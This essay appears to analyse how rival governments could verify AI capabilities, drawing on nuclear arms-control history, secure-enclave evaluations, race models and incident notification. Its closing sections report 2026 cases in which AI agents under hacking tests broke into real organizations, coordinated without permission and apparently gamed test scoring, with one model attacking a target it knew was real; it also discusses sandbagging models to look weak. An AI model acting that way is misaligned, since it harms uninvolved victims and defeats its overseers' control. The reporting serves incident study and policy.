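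CORRTEX could have leaked much more than this. Its cable picks up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which an expert could use to work out details of the bomb's design. According to Lamb, the Americans designed their recording equipment to avoid measuring these details and could insist that Soviet equipment do the same. The agreement for the experiment was 105 pages long and allowed each side to search the other's luggage. In July, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, and samples of soil and rock in crates that belonged to three members of the American team. American officials called it a misunderstanding. The Nevada explosion was only meant to demonstrate the monitoring methods, so the Americans did not have to let Soviet scientists near a test of a new weapon.

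On the day of the second explosion, the White House announced that CORRTEX had proved effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The White House was not neutral, since it had said in August that it hoped the experiment would persuade the Soviets to accept the method. But the treaty was ratified in 1990, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the scientists with making this possible. Better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev also helped. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought getting to know the American physicists mattered more than the monitoring procedures.

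### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Inspectors who measure the radiation from a warhead can learn a lot about its design. An information barrier prevents this by having a machine take the measurement, analyze it and show only a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system that would confirm only a few properties, such as whether an object contained more than an agreed mass of plutonium.

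The host needs to know that such a machine won't leak secrets, and the inspector needs to know that the host hasn't rigged it. The host also knows what the machine will miss. If the agreed minimum were two kilograms of plutonium and the warhead contained four, the host could remove nearly half and still pass.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) illustrates this with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of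 the last pair.

Suppose each bag held 40 marbles and each of the last two buckets already held 713. Bob counts 753 in both. He can tell the bags were equal, but he can't work out the 40 because he never saw the 713. If Alice's second bag held only 30 marbles, she would have to hide the difference by putting ten extra marbles in one bucket beforehand. Bob would miss this only if he happened to leave that pair until last, a chance of one in ten. If they repeated the whole procedure, her chance of fooling him both times would be one in a hundred.

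*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) gives a fuller version for warheads. The host fires neutrons through a trusted reference warhead and through the warhead under inspection, and detectors behind each one count the neutrons that get through. Before the test, the host secretly loads every detector with a "negative" of the expected image, so that the two add up to the same total everywhere. If a genuine warhead would produce 3,200 counts at one point, the host loads 1,800 there and the inspector sees 5,000. A warhead with some plutonium missing might let through 3,500 neutrons, for a total of 5,300. Random variation is only about 70 counts either way, so the inspector would notice the extra 300.

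A cheating host could load a different negative for the fake warhead. The inspector therefore decides at the last minute which set of detectors goes behind which object, so the host has only a 50% chance of a correct match each round. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds.

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, liked the last-minute choice but found serious problems with the rest of the method. It proves only that the objects match. If nobody can vouch for the reference warhead, it could be an empty container and every other object could still match it. A failed test also leaks information. If the neutron source didn't switch on, the inspector would see 1,800 at that point instead of 5,000 and could work out the missing 3,200.

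*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) showed that the comparison works on ordinary objects without electronics. But researchers have not fully worked out the best procedure after decades of trying, according to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*. The idea is promising but has no record of use between rivals.

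### Exchanging only results

The simplest way to protect secrets in AI testing is for each country to test its own models. The two countries' institutes agree on a type of task, the number of attempts and what counts as success, then exchange only their scores, keeping their questions, logs and elicitation methods private. Bucknall and colleagues use the word "coordination", as opposed to "collaboration", for work that countries do separately towards a common goal.

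The scores may be hard to compare, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes found when they tested school arithmetic. Rivals could reduce this problem by first running their tests on the same open-weight model. If they got similar scores, a later difference between an American model and a Chinese one would be more likely to be real. In the Joint Verification Experiment, both sides likewise measured the same explosion.

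This check would do nothing to stop a government from lying about a model that only it can test.

### Using a neutral evaluator

An outside body could test both countries' models and give both governments the results. It would need access to the models and to any secret test questions, but neither government would see the other's material. Because it would know both countries' secrets, it would be an attractive target for spies. Its staff would also have to be independent, unlike many of the first UN inspectors in Iraq.

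The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) played part of this role in a 2026 trial with Google. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that AVERI's staff encrypted the questions, then decrypted and graded a Google model's answers. But employees of AVERI and Google wrote the paper together, and Beijing might not accept an evaluator that Google accepts. Singapore's AI safety institute, which also supplied questions for the trial, might be easier for China to accept than an American evaluator, even though the institute belongs to the international testing network.

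### Hiding the model and the questions

The Google trial used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and each side compares this with the fingerprint of the program it agreed to. The developer then sends the model weights and the tester sends the questions. The program runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

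If either side also wants to hide part of its own code, the enclave can restrict that part to an approved list of operations that can't send data out, such as adding two sets of numbers.

In 2024 the British AI safety institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried an early version. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the test took less than two hours once the model and data were in place. But the model was GPT-2, which was old and public, and Trask and colleagues say the test used only five rows of a public biology dataset. The trial showed that a government and a company could agree on what to run, but neither risked revealing real secrets.

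The 2026 trial did involve secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are not public, and AVERI used questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. The questions covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and other dangers, and had not been given to any model before. Singapore's institute ran a separate set about harmful content in that country. The paper doesn't report the number of questions or the scores, so it is evidence that the method can run, but not that it measures danger well.

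The protection was also incomplete. Removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not check all the code that handled its questions. Google also ran the cloud service and the system that verified the chip's signature. AVERI knew it could not inspect some of the code and accepted the arrangement, but a rival government might well refuse.

Data in an enclave stays secret only if the chip's manufacturer and the computer's owner do not collude against the user. In this trial the chips came from Intel and Nvidia, and the computer belonged to Google. A Chinese institute that brought secret questions to such a machine would have to trust three American companies, all subject to American law. Chinese chips would give the Americans the same problem. A tester can avoid the problem by downloading an open-weight model and asking the questions in private, but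 the leading American models are closed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of secure enclaves for testing as medium and estimates they could be ready in one to four years. It is unclear how well current versions would withstand a determined attack, and a secure system might need new chips. The trial used a single Nvidia chip, but the largest models would need many connected chips.

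The results can leak information too. AVERI's graders read the model's full answers, which would be useful training data if the test were about hacking. Software can grade some tests, such as a simulated break-in, inside the enclave, so that only a score has to leave. A single total reveals less than a result for every task, but it makes mistakes in the test harder to find.

### Starting with less sensitive subjects

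Two governments could begin by testing older models on public questions and sharing all the results. This would be safe but would teach them little about the newest models.

The Joint Verification Experiment suggests that it would be better to start with a demonstration. Its explosions were demonstrations, but the scientists used the same equipment that would later monitor real weapons tests. An AI version might use an enclave to test whether an open-weight model can break into an invented network. Nobody would lose much if the enclave leaked, and engineers from both countries could try to break its protections before either side trusted it with a secret model.

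### Could a developer cheat?

A partner that sees only a score has little reason to believe it, because the developer could have submitted a different or weakened model. The 2024 trial did not protect against swapped models, though Beers and Toner mention such protection as a feature for future systems.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security hardware for AI chips that could prove a test ran on the relevant model and that the developer ran certain tests at regular intervals during training. But the hardware would have to be in working data centers, and each government would have to trust equipment in places where it least wants foreign technology.

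For models in public use, testers could run a cheaper check by buying ordinary accounts, asking some of the same questions at unpredictable times and seeing whether the answers resemble those from the official test. But the developer could read those questions, so the testers could not safely reuse them. The check also wouldn't work for a model that only the company's staff or the military can use.

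Choosing the model at the last minute could make tests of unreleased models harder to rig. A developer could store encrypted copies of its ten newest models, and the testers could pick one at random. A developer that weakened only one model could not count on the testers picking it. However, it could still leave its best model out of the ten, much as a country could present a set of matching warheads that were all empty.

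Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for the developer to train a model to fail them, but the developer could still weaken the model's hacking skills in general. The testers could check for this by training the model further inside the enclave to see whether the skills come back quickly. This would take more time and computing power, and the testers would have to trust the enclave to protect their elicitation methods.

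A high score on secret questions is more convincing than a low one, because a developer can make a strong model look weak but can't easily make a weak model solve problems it has never seen. Tests that reveal little are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. This is still useful, because a government that learns its rival has a dangerous model can start preparing. But if the two sides only exchanged scores, a government could exaggerate its own. Marleau and colleagues mention Saddam Hussein, who said he wanted his neighbors to think he had nuclear weapons.

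All these protections take time to negotiate. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed their work more than any lack of computing power did, even though the participants were on good terms. American and Soviet scientists met in July 1986 to compare their measuring methods, about two years before the first joint explosion. The treaty limit stayed at 150 kilotons throughout, but an AI company could replace its best model several times in two years.

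## Whether knowing who is ahead calms or speeds up a race

Even a joint test that protects every secret will usually show how good each country's model is. A country may rush if it learns that its lead is small, or take more care if it learns that its lead is large. Researchers have used mathematical models of races to work out which effect is stronger.

### A race in which caution costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for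 everyone, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is greater by *D*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the laggard can draw level by choosing *s* − *D*. By going very slightly lower it would win, which is worth about *s* − *D* to it. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. The two options are equally good when

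*s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* = *D*/*e*.

Armstrong and his colleagues find that the leader chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, because the laggard would overtake a more careful leader. If *D*/*e* is greater than 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.3, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.2, which would be worth almost 0.2 points to the laggard, compared with 0.15 for letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader takes every precaution.

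### What secrecy changes

Now suppose each team knows only its own capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Armstrong and colleagues show that each of two teams then chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 + *e*, again up to a limit of 1. Stronger teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway.

If enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, whatever its rival's capability. The risk is 40% if it wins. If a joint test then reveals that the rival's capability is 0.8, the lead is only 0.1 and the risk doubles to 80%. If the test reveals a capability of 0.3 instead, the lead is 0.6 and the risk disappears. The two governments therefore can't know whether the test will raise or lower the risk until they see the result.

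Averaging over all possible pairs of teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster for an enmity of 0.5:

| What the two teams know | Risk when µ = 1 | Risk when µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% |

When µ is 1, dropping every precaution gains a team as much as the largest possible difference in skill. When µ is 2, skill matters more, so every kind of race is at least as safe as before. Openness is safer than secrecy when µ is 1 but slightly less safe when µ is 2, with the switch at about 1.67. According to the paper's abstract, risk grows as teams learn more about each other, but the paper's formulas support this only for some values of µ.

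Complete ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether reducing safety will help. When µ is 1, a team that lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 60%, but its average payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.74. Governments can't choose this ignorance because their companies constantly measure their own models, so the practical choice is between the other two rows.

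### When luck matters

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. In its model, the number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is 52% when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 88% when *m* is 20.

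They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to succeed. With openness, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover a close race cut back sharply on safety. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

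The reason is that close rivals change their behavior quickly when luck has more influence on who wins. If a small advantage no longer guarantees victory, two evenly matched states have much less reason to sacrifice safety for it. Under secrecy, a state that knows it is weak but can't see how capable its rival is changes its behavior more slowly.

The race for the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can grow. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they spent far more on it and kept it secret. If AI follows this pattern, exchanging capability results will be safest early, when nobody is sure what works, and most dangerous near the end, when governments will probably want the results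 most.

### The assumptions behind the results

The assumption of a single winner matters most. Enmity measures how much a state loses by coming second, so it is low in a race with no final prize. With a lead of 0.1, the risk is 80% when enmity is 0.5 and zero when enmity is 0.1. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise attributes an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI as capable as people across most tasks, will gain a huge and lasting advantage. It proposes making the country more resilient so that such a race is less dangerous.

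The models also assume that everyone knows how likely a disaster is at each level of safety. But a developer may cut a precaution because it wrongly thinks the precaution is useless. A joint test that exposed the mistake could make both countries more careful, even if it also showed that the race was close.

Both papers treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, but several companies compete within each country. In Armstrong's model, with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk under full openness from 42% to 67%. A wide gap between the United States and China would not calm two American companies that were nearly level with each other.

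In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the loser's precautions matter too, the risk rose, because each state got less of the benefit of its own caution and so invested less in being careful. This version seems closer to AI development, since a company in second place still trains and releases its models.

Finally, a laggard in these models can only cut corners or accept defeat. It can't negotiate, steal the leader's work or attack.

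A wide gap may be less calming if the laggard is desperate. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of a risky technology race, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a dangerous technology only if it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a possible bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize is large, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap falls within a certain range.

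### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap". Khrushchev hoped, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, that the United States would give up a race it thought it was losing, but the United States sped up its own program.

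American Corona satellites began returning photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true figures for 1961 at 40 American missiles and four Soviet ones, which means the United States was ahead.

Spending did not fall once they knew this. President Kennedy had asked for more defense money in July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the defense budget grew in each of the next two years. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. Relations did not improve quickly either. American officials announced their lead in October 1961, and the Cuban missile crisis came a year later. Historians often count the Soviet Union's weakness in long-range missiles among Khrushchev's reasons for sending shorter-range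 ones to Cuba.

The photographs may still have helped, since the United States might have built even more missiles if it had gone on believing it was behind, though nobody can observe that alternative. But the case gives little support to the idea that a country relaxes when it discovers it is far ahead. The Americans had other reasons to build missiles, including the dispute over Berlin and programs already under way.

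Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the buildup by credibly revealing its true strength. This is plausible for the late 1950s, when American fear drove much of the spending. But the missile race is an imperfect test of their model, because once both countries had working missiles, they were competing over numbers, with no point at which one of them would win.

Their other two cases better fit the prediction that revealing a close race speeds it up, but they are also open to dispute. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, revealed a close race in 1957 and made President Eisenhower give priority to a delayed American satellite project. South Africa built nuclear weapons secretly without setting off a race with its rivals. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate their model, and four examples cannot show how often it is right.

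Khrushchev also had a good reason not to admit the truth. An enemy that knew he had only four missiles, and where they were, might have tried to destroy them.

### Visible projects as targets

An AI project could face the same danger. Large data centers give off a lot of heat and are hard to hide underground, and a country that sees its rival about to gain a decisive advantage may prefer to attack first. Research by Bas and Coe, cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, found that when states tried to acquire new weapons, the estimated time until a weapon was ready predicted preventive war better than the existence of the program did. A joint test showing that a model was months from a dangerous threshold would provide such an estimate.

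Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of attack could instead keep the peace, a proposal they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They claim that sole control of superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, so other countries would sabotage any project that seemed close to achieving it. If every government expected this, none would have much reason to try.

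The sabotage could start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers and wider hostilities. Starting small gives the other side a chance to stop. The attacker needs to be able to tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs ordinary chatbots, so Hendrycks and his coauthors want inspections and other transparency measures. They think the threat of sabotage would give countries leverage to demand them.

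Both sides agree that a visible project is easier to attack, but they disagree about whether visibility makes war more or less likely. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the danger of attack exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that poor visibility makes it worse by making governments more likely to attack early or by mistake. They concede that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

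### Can governments see enough?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can reliably judge a rival's progress. They can count chips and data centers, but these may be poor guides. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. Governments could also overestimate a rival. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a rush towards superintelligence and attack.

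Arnold also describes how each side's fear of attack could increase the other's. A country that thinks its rival is about to attack has a reason to attack first, and the rival knows this. More information would help only if it arrived in time and both sides trusted it. The spying needed to get it could make matters worse, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the work too.

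Hendrycks proposes that sabotage would be justified once AI research is fully automated. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats this point as very late, since some people expect progress from there to be too fast to stop. AI also takes over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that deterrence can work without a precise limit. American generals, for example, have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response.

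Sabotage might only delay an AI project, because developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A country that expects only a delay may keep going.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, that a country loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. This reasonably defends sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it doesn't show that the threat would deter one.

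The most serious difficulty for joint testing is that MAIM gives the leading country a reason to understate its progress if it expects its rival to use test results to decide when to attack. MIRI's essay also argues that the proposal is circular, because a country needs good information to make a credible threat but is supposed to get that information by making the threat.

### What games and recent models add

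Role-playing games give some idea of how people might behave under this pressure. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. In other exercises described in MIRI's essay, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly. Progress slowed on both sides but never stopped. The essay notes that the sample is small, and players do not face the consequences of a real war.

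RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result mathematically. In its model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding the possibility of a first strike makes the situation less stable. As in any such model, the result depends on the assumed payoffs.

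Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as the facts. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what could make a country attack to stop a rival's progress. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper suggests that the danger is greatest if leaders believe AI will be extremely powerful. A joint test that convinced both governments that AI will be this powerful could make them more careful with their own models, but it could also make them more afraid of each other's.

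### Which information calms which government

Evidence of a wide lead should calm the leader most, though the missile gap shows that a leader may keep building anyway. It should also calm a laggard that can accept second place, but it could alarm one that expects to be dominated and has the weapons to prevent that. China has nuclear weapons, so American officials should not assume that proof of a large American lead would make Beijing give up.

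Evidence that a race is close is the most dangerous kind to exchange, because it gives both sides a reason to cut corners. This is a particular problem for the United States and China if, as McGuire believes, China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up. The two governments could reduce the danger by comparing testing methods, or by confirming that each had tested for a particular threat, without exchanging scores that show whose best models are ahead.

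Information about precautions is more promising than information about who is ahead, which does not show either side whether the other is being careful. In the race with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's average payoff is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0.1. If both took every precaution, the leader would still win and get 1, and the laggard would get 0.5. The laggard would be tempted to cheat, because it could win with a safety level just under 0.9. But if each side could reliably check the other's precautions and respond to any cheating in time, both would be much better off.

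Evidence about shared dangers could also help, though models differ on whether it would. Suppose a government values winning at 10, losing at 5 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 0.5, because losing is half as far below winning as a disaster is. If a joint test persuades it to value a disaster at −15 instead, enmity falls to 0.2, and the risk with a lead of 0.1 drops from 80% to 50%. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the fear of coming second makes countries race however large the disaster could be. This is most plausible when each government expects the other to go ahead regardless, since holding back would then not protect it.

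Governments can also make falling behind less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A country would have less reason to rush or attack if it could show that its nuclear forces and power grid would survive a rival's breakthrough. Its own government would have to believe this first, and an honest test might show that the grid would fail.

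## False alarms, late warnings and tests that reach other countries' systems

An incident channel needs a rule for when to send a notice. If the threshold is low, the receiving government gets many notices about trivial events, and its staff may stop reading them carefully. But serious incidents often look minor at first, so a sender with a high threshold may not report the one that matters. Several AI agents entered other people's systems in 2026, and the victims waited days to months for a warning.

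### How often an alarm means an attack

Suppose a country investigates 20,000 suspected intrusions into important networks, and one in 200 is a deliberate attack by another state. That makes 100 attacks and 19,900 other events, such as ordinary crime, faulty software and runaway AI agents. A warning system raises an alarm for 95% of the attacks, or 95, and for 2% of the other events, or 398. Only 95 of the 493 alarms, about 19%, are therefore triggered by attacks.

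The country could make the alarm more or less sensitive, with results like these:

| Alarm setting | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99% of attacks, sounds for 10% of other events | 99 | 1 | 1,990 | 5% |
| Catches 95%, sounds for 2% | 95 | 5 | 398 | 19% |
| Catches 60%, sounds for 0.1% | 60 | 40 | 20 | 75% |

The numbers are invented, but any real alarm involves the same trade-off. The strictest setting gives the most believable alarms and misses 40 attacks.

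How likely an alarm is to be correct also depends on how common attacks are. If one suspected intrusion in 20 were a state attack, as might happen during a military crisis, alarms at the middle setting would be correct 71% of the time instead of 19%. Officials are therefore right to take alarms more seriously in a crisis. But if fear makes them overestimate how common attacks have become, they will trust every alarm too much.

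If a second, independent alarm with the same error rates also sounds, the chance of an attack rises from 19% to 92%. But two alarms that both react to very fast password theft are not independent, since a runaway agent would set off both. A notice from the other government is useful partly because that government can see the agent's side of the event.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. They had followed the usual procedure and asked Norway's foreign ministry on 21 December to warn neighboring countries of a launch between 15 January and 10 February, according to the Nuclear Museum. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, says thirty countries, including Russia, received a warning.

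Notice of the launch never reached the Russian radar crews, and accounts differ on where it stopped. The Nuclear Museum says it never reached Russian officials, while the Jamestown Foundation reported that it got lost in the Russian bureaucracy on the way to the missile force's command center. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station saw what looked like a four-stage missile. Its altitude and range resembled those of the Trident II, a nuclear missile that American submarines carry, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022).

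Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, but this one was much bigger than the earlier ones. A crew that had read the letter but overlooked the rocket's size might still have been surprised. With a launch window of almost four weeks, they would also have had little idea what to expect on a particular morning.

The alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. A former CIA official called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) questions that judgment. According to EUCOM, the Russians quickly worked out that the rocket was heading away from their airspace, and reports differ greatly on whether Yeltsin came close to authorizing an attack. The danger may therefore have been smaller than the story's fame suggests.

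Four years later Norway gave notice of another research launch. Russian sensors detected it, and the missile force calmly announced that the rocket had posed no threat.

Norway sent its warning before the 1995 alert, but it never got from the office that handled letters to the people watching the radar. A better line between the two governments would therefore not have prevented the alert. A notice about an AI agent would have to be passed even further after it arrived. If it went to a finance or foreign ministry, somebody there would have to recognize its importance and get it to the technicians at the hospital, possibly at night.

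### India's accidental missile

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, where it damaged some homes but hurt nobody. The two armies' top commanders had a hotline, but unnamed people told BNN Bloomberg (2022) that India did not use it. They said Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because a first assessment suggested that something was wrong.

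India may have sent word another way. An Indian source claimed in an article that India had told Pakistan about the accident before the Pakistani military's press conference on the evening of 10 March, but would not say when or whom India had told. Pakistani officials denied receiving any message by hotline or any other route. Responding to the article, CASS, a Pakistani think tank, pointed out that no official Indian statement mentioned a message. CASS is not neutral on this, but India could have settled the question by publishing the time of the message.

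At that press conference, Pakistan's military spokesman described the missile as "certainly unarmed" and left India to explain its intentions, according to the Stimson Center's *Political incentives will determine the next India Pakistan missile agreement*. Pakistani officials complained of more than 24 hours of silence from India. India acknowledged the launch on 11 March and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). An Indian inquiry later found instead that staff had departed from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed three officers, according to Kadidal's *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*. Pakistan rejected India's response as inadequate and demanded a joint investigation.

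India and Pakistan had no agreement to warn each other of cruise missile tests, according to *BrahMos misadventure* (2022), an opinion piece in The Express Tribune. Such an agreement would not have helped, since nobody can give advance notice of an accident. Pakistan needed a call within minutes saying that the launch was a mistake and the missile carried no warhead. India could have explained the cause later. Its first public explanation came only after two days and proved incomplete.

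Luck and Pakistan's restraint prevented something worse. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, reported that the missile hit no civilians or military targets. India's government later told a court that the accident could have led to a "warlike situation", according to the headline of The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

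### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In the AI incidents of 2026, the organizations running the agents often didn't know what their agents had done, whereas India must have known very quickly that it had launched a missile.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and the credentials for its internal messaging system, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI had given them a hacking test, and some of the tasks may have had no solution.

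Two researchers from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behavior. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents seemed to be acting mainly to find out how software would score their test. The researchers had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records, and the data they had missed a small part of the activity.

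The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in. The company had informed the police but did not know which model the attacker had used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about activity inside its own network. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion, and that its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI computer. The two companies realized they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after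 its agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May one internal team saw agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to the same hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so most alarms from it will be false, and people who know this will want strong evidence before they stop the test.

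### Anthropic, the British institute and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 systems, and Claude used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's network. In the third, Claude broke into a company's web application after scanning about 9,000 targets.

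The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic found all three on Friday 24 July and sent warnings on Monday 27 July, so at least one victim went roughly three months or more without a warning. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. As of 30 July, Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was untrue because of a misunderstanding with the company that helped run the tests. One model recognized that its target was real and attacked anyway, while another stopped when it reached the same conclusion. A government targeted this way would have found it hard to say what the agents "intended", and the answer would have differed between two models from the same company.

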